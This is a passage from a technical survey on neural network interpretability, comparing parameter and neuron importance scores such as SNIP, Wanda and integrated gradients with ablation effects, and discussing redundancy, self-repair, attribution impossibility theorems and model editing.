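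It also doesn't rule out a few neurons with large effects, since a few neurons may barely change a rank correlation over all of them. Averaging over many reasoning tokens can make a neuron that matters a lot to one fact hard to detect. For instance, the knowledge neurons Dai and colleagues found had easily measurable effects on single answers.

### Reasoning-specific neurons

Mishra tried to isolate the parts of a model that matter specifically to reasoning by subtracting each part's importance on comparable text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning text. For attention heads, this difference was too noisy to be useful. For most selection sizes, the ranking based on it differed from the ordinary ranking no more than two difference-based rankings, each computed on one half of the data, differed from each other.

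Mishra removed the top-ranked neurons from each ranking and compared how much the loss on reasoning tokens increased. Removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by 0.007 to 0.085.

| Neurons removed | Highest reasoning-specific scores | Highest ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing the reasoning-specific neurons did less damage than removing the generally important ones, so Mishra infers that protecting them during pruning would also work less well. This is sensible for pruning, since a model can't reason without its general abilities.

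But these losses don't show whether the contrast failed to isolate reasoning. The reasoning-specific neurons mattered far more than random ones, and one would expect the neurons that all text depends on to matter even more. To settle the question, one would need to measure how much each set matters for text that needs no reasoning. Christ and colleagues made that comparison for mathematics and found that subtracting a second ranking spared the other abilities. The two results are compatible, because Christ and colleagues scored individual weights with Wanda, while Mishra scored neurons with attribution patching.

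## Why do a parameter's score and its effect come apart?

Some scores are poor approximations of a parameter's effect. For example, SNIP ignores curvature and drops the sign of the change, and scores summed over a group of parameters can cancel out. But a score and an effect can differ even when both are exact, because they measure different things.

### Two neurons with the same job

Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer. Their activations are $a=1$ and $b=1$, and the output is

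$$F(a,b)=\min(1,a+b)$$

| Measurement | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or SNIP score | 0 for each | Does a slight change in one neuron alter the output? |
| Removing one neuron | 0 for either | Does the output depend on this neuron while the other is present? |
| Removing both | 1 | Does the output depend on having at least one of them? |
| Removing one after the other has gone | 1 | Does the output depend on this neuron once the other is missing? |
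| Integrated gradients, scaling both together | 0.5 for each | How much of the joint effect should each neuron get credit for? |
| Wanda score | 1 for each | How much does the sum $a+b$ change without this neuron? |

Integrated gradients increases both activations together from 0 to 1, so $a=b=\alpha$. The gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each neuron scores 0.5. If only one neuron is scaled and the other stays at 1, its score is 0, which equals the effect of removing it alone. For Wanda, $a$ and $b$ are the inputs to an output whose two weights are both 1.

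Every number in the table is correct, but it would be wrong to prune both neurons because each has a SNIP score of 0, or to expect removing one to have an effect of 0.5.

Removing pairs of neurons would reveal the redundancy, but the 36,864 MLP neurons in Dai and colleagues' version of BERT form about 679 million pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs less compute, for cases where some of the important components are already known. It ablates each of the other components, first with the known components present and then with them removed, and ranks the other components by how much their effect grows when the known ones are removed.

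In the name task from the circuit experiments, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it is converted to a probability.) Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

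The conditional ranking found the eight backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablations and 0.58 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. This test gives the conditional method an advantage, because researchers first identified these backups in much the same way, by removing the main heads and seeing which others contributed more. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the conditional method's area under the curve fell to 0.40. A gradient score computed both with and without the three main heads reached 0.938, almost matching the conditional ablations. The gradients were therefore adequate, but a score computed only on the intact model could not show what would happen after the removal.

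Integrated gradients can detect the redundancy in the two-neuron example because both neurons are active, but it can miss a backup neuron that activates only when another is removed. If $b=1-a$ and $a$ is 1 in the normal run, then $b$ is 0 in that run and rises to 1 when $a$ is removed. The score multiplies an average gradient by the neuron's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, that distance is 0 for $b$, so $b$ scores 0, the same as a neuron that never does anything.

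### Self-repair

Backups are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for an ablation. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect (what its output adds to the answer's logit) with the change in the logit when they ablate the component. If a head adds 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

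In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The developers had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause here. It had been one explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might train the network to work without them.

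Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when a single head is ablated, in several families of models. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and the model sometimes overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model produces its output. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as only indicative.

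The amount of repair can depend on the size of the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models on the name task after ablating heads whose direct effects added up to 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. Heads that contribute very different amounts in two models can therefore have the same ablation effect. Self-repair also followed milder damage. Storing the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. These results concern one task, and larger models may still repair other abilities well.

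Researchers disagree about what the repairing components are doing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of them are not backups that switch on after damage. They are "counterweights", which oppose a signal in proportion to its strength and so oppose it less when an ablation weakens it. To test this, the researchers varied the signal gradually in the one or two neurons that mattered most when a model judged statements true or false. They fitted each downstream unit's contribution $E$ with a straight line:

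$$E(\lambda)=c+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the neuron's normal activation and −1 at its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Of 81 units in four models, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as expected for counterweights. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

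This is good evidence against components that switch on suddenly, at least within the range tested. But a backup's contribution can also change linearly with the signal. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=-1$, a unit contributes nothing in the normal run and 1 when the signal is removed ($\lambda=0$). Both processes may also occur together. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, weaker opposition from known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and larger contributions from other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51.

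Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component, lowers the measured effect of the ablation. It also lowers any score that estimates that effect accurately, such as integrated gradients applied to one neuron at a time. SNIP and attribution patching include how later layers respond to small changes, but those layers may respond differently to a large one. Yu and Ananiadou's score, like Wanda, leaves out later layers' responses, so it can rank a neuron highly even when removing that neuron changes little.

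An experimenter can detect self-repair by ablating the component twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their usual activations. The difference between the two effects is the amount of repair. Which effect better measures the component's importance depends on the purpose. The second effect is the component's direct contribution, which is needed to explain the model's normal computation, while the first shows how the model will behave after the ablation, which matters to someone hoping to remove a fact.

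### States the model never met in training

An ablation can also do damage that has little to do with what the component contributes, because it can create combinations of activations that no text would produce and that the model was never trained to handle.

Ahmad and colleagues use a scale that measures how far an ablation moves a neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The scale puts the true statement at $\lambda=1$, the false one at $\lambda=-1$, and the midpoint, an activation of 2, at $\lambda=0$. Setting the neuron to zero puts it at $\lambda=-2$, well beyond its value on the false statement. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching can therefore measure different effects for the same neuron, and trying all three shows how much the result depends on the choice.

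Zeroing also tends to change the size of the residual stream more than the alternatives do. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zeroing or holding the divisor in the final normalisation constant during the ablation. Patching in an activation from another prompt uses a value that occurs naturally, though it may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run.

This problem affects the experiment used to test a score more than the score itself. SNIP and Wanda use only the model's normal activations, though Wanda's pruning procedure recomputes them as it prunes. But integrated gradients takes gradients at partly scaled activations, where the model may behave unusually.

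One remedy is to retrain the model after the removal so that it can adapt to the missing part. This suits tests of input scores, because deleting pixels from every training image also deletes the information in them. It suits tests of stored facts less well, because the model can relearn a fact in other weights if the training data still contain it. Good performance after retraining then shows that the model can manage without the removed weights, but those weights may originally have held the fact.

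Matched controls don't have this drawback. Eswar and colleagues argue that unfamiliar states can't explain their results, because they compare removing a score's lowest-ranked rows with removing equally many of its highest-ranked ones. They expect any general disruption from deleting rows to cancel out, but it would do so only if both sets caused the same disruption. Removing rows with large outputs may push the model further from its normal states, and a score that favours such rows would then look better than it is. Their layer-matched controls help, but removing random rows with similar output sizes would test this more directly. Gong and colleagues came closer to such a control by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output.

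### What theory rules out

Integrated gradients always needs a baseline. In the two-neuron example, a baseline of 0.5 for both activations would give each neuron a score of 0, because $F$ is already 1 there. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that no method can satisfy completeness (scores that add up to the change in output) without a baseline. Computing the ranking with several baselines shows how much it depends on that choice.

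A stronger result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem concerns attempts to infer from a score how the output responds when an input moves within a small range around its current value. It has two main assumptions:

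- The baseline is, at least partly, outside that small range.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no test based on the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a test detects one kind of behaviour with probability at least p in every model that has it, then it also gives a false alarm with probability at least p in some model that has the other kind.

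Three functions of a single activation $h$ show why. The baseline is 0 and the current value is 1.

| Output | Integrated gradients | Effect of removal | Effect of a slight increase in $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | None | None |
| $\lvert h-\tfrac12\rvert-\tfrac12$ | 0 | None | Output rises |
| $\tfrac12-\lvert h-\tfrac12\rvert$ | 0 | None | Output falls |

The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, which are the same for all three functions. It correctly predicts the effect of removal but gives no information about the effect of a slight increase. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a slight increase in all three cases, but its values of 0, 1 and −1 wrongly suggest that removal would have a different effect in each case.

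The theorem describes the worst case, and the scores might be more accurate on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients was about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The reliable alternative is to change the input many times and observe the output, which takes about 20,000 runs in one of their examples with ten inputs.

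The proof is for input features, but the reasoning also applies to neurons if we treat an activation as the input and the later layers as the model. A baseline of zero meets the first assumption unless the activation is already close to zero, and the later layers of a large model are probably varied enough to meet the second. It is less certain that the reasoning extends to single weights, because the architecture limits how the output can vary with one weight. SNIP and Wanda are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

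The theorem also doesn't affect the main use of integrated gradients in ablation studies. When only one neuron is scaled, its score still equals the effect of removing it, however the output behaves at intermediate scales. But the score may not predict what happens when someone strengthens the neuron slightly or fine-tunes it.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their learned rankings, which depend only on the order of the scores and come from optimising the task itself. Being exempt from the theorem doesn't prove that the rankings work, so their experiments have to show whether they do.

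Redundancy also limits rankings when several models are equally good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) all at once. If one trained model relies on feature A and another on its near-duplicate B, a faithful ranking will differ between the two models. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves A and B tied. The two neurons in the first example are similarly tied, so ranking one above the other would be arbitrary.

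### Scores from randomised networks

A score that reflects what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising a network's layers one after another, starting with the output layer. They measured the rank correlation between each image's absolute pixel scores before and after randomisation. For integrated gradients on handwritten digits, the correlation stayed close to 1, which suggested that the scores hardly depended on the learned weights.

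Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied that the comparison was flawed. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and because the baseline was an all-black image, those pixels score exactly 0 in any network. These shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1, whatever the other scores are. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. When they kept all the pixels but also kept the scores' signs, it eventually fell to 0.

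The remaining correlation of 0.4 arises because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Bright pixels therefore tend to get larger positive or negative scores, even from a random network. Multiplying the same images by random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42. The reply shows convincingly that the original measure misjudged integrated gradients, but it covers only one dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly don't claim it shows that the method is trustworthy.

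The same test is useful for parameter scores, with the same precautions. Neurons that are inactive on the calibration set score zero before and after randomisation, which can inflate the correlation. SNIP scores include the weight's magnitude, which stays the same in layers that are not randomised. A fair evaluation would compare the observed correlation with one obtained by multiplying the weights by random numbers.

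Wanda would fail the test by design, because its scores for a layer depend only on that layer's weights and inputs. Randomising every later layer would leave those scores unchanged.

### Edits can add what ablations can only remove

An editing experiment can also disagree with a score because an edit can do more than remove what a neuron contributes. Ablating MLP neuron $i$ removes its current contribution to the residual stream, $m_iv_i$. Editing its value vector can add $m_id$, where the editor chooses the vector $d$. The size of this added term depends on the neuron's activation $m_i$ and how large a change the editor allows, not on $v_i$.

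Suppose an early layer puts "Dublin" 3 logits ahead of "Cork", and a later neuron with an activation of 0.5 adds nothing to either logit. Ablating the later neuron leaves the lead unchanged. But if an editor changes the neuron's value vector so that each unit of activation adds 8 to the logit for "Cork", the neuron adds 4 and "Cork" wins by 1, even though the early layer still favours "Dublin" by 3.

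An edit can also work in a layer before the one that stores the fact. It can change the description of Ireland that the storage layer receives, so that the layer retrieves something else, or it can add a signal for "Cork" that later layers carry forward. Hase and colleagues left testing their override hypothesis to future work.

The gradients show why a good place to edit need not have a high score. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the MLP layer. At a single position in the text, the gradient for the value vector is

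$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=m_i\,g$$

The right-hand side does not contain $v_i$. For small changes, every neuron in the layer can therefore move the output in the same direction, and the most active one needs the smallest change to its weights. The signed SNIP products for the same value vector sum to $m_i\,(v_i\cdot g)$, which does depend on $v_i$. A neuron can therefore score zero because its current contribution is irrelevant to the answer, yet still be an excellent place to insert a new contribution.

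An experimenter could distinguish overriding from erasure by ablating the suspected storage site before and after the edit. If ablation lowers the logit for "Dublin" by as much after the edit as before it, the old association is probably intact. The best existing evidence for overriding comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments on unlearning planted facts.
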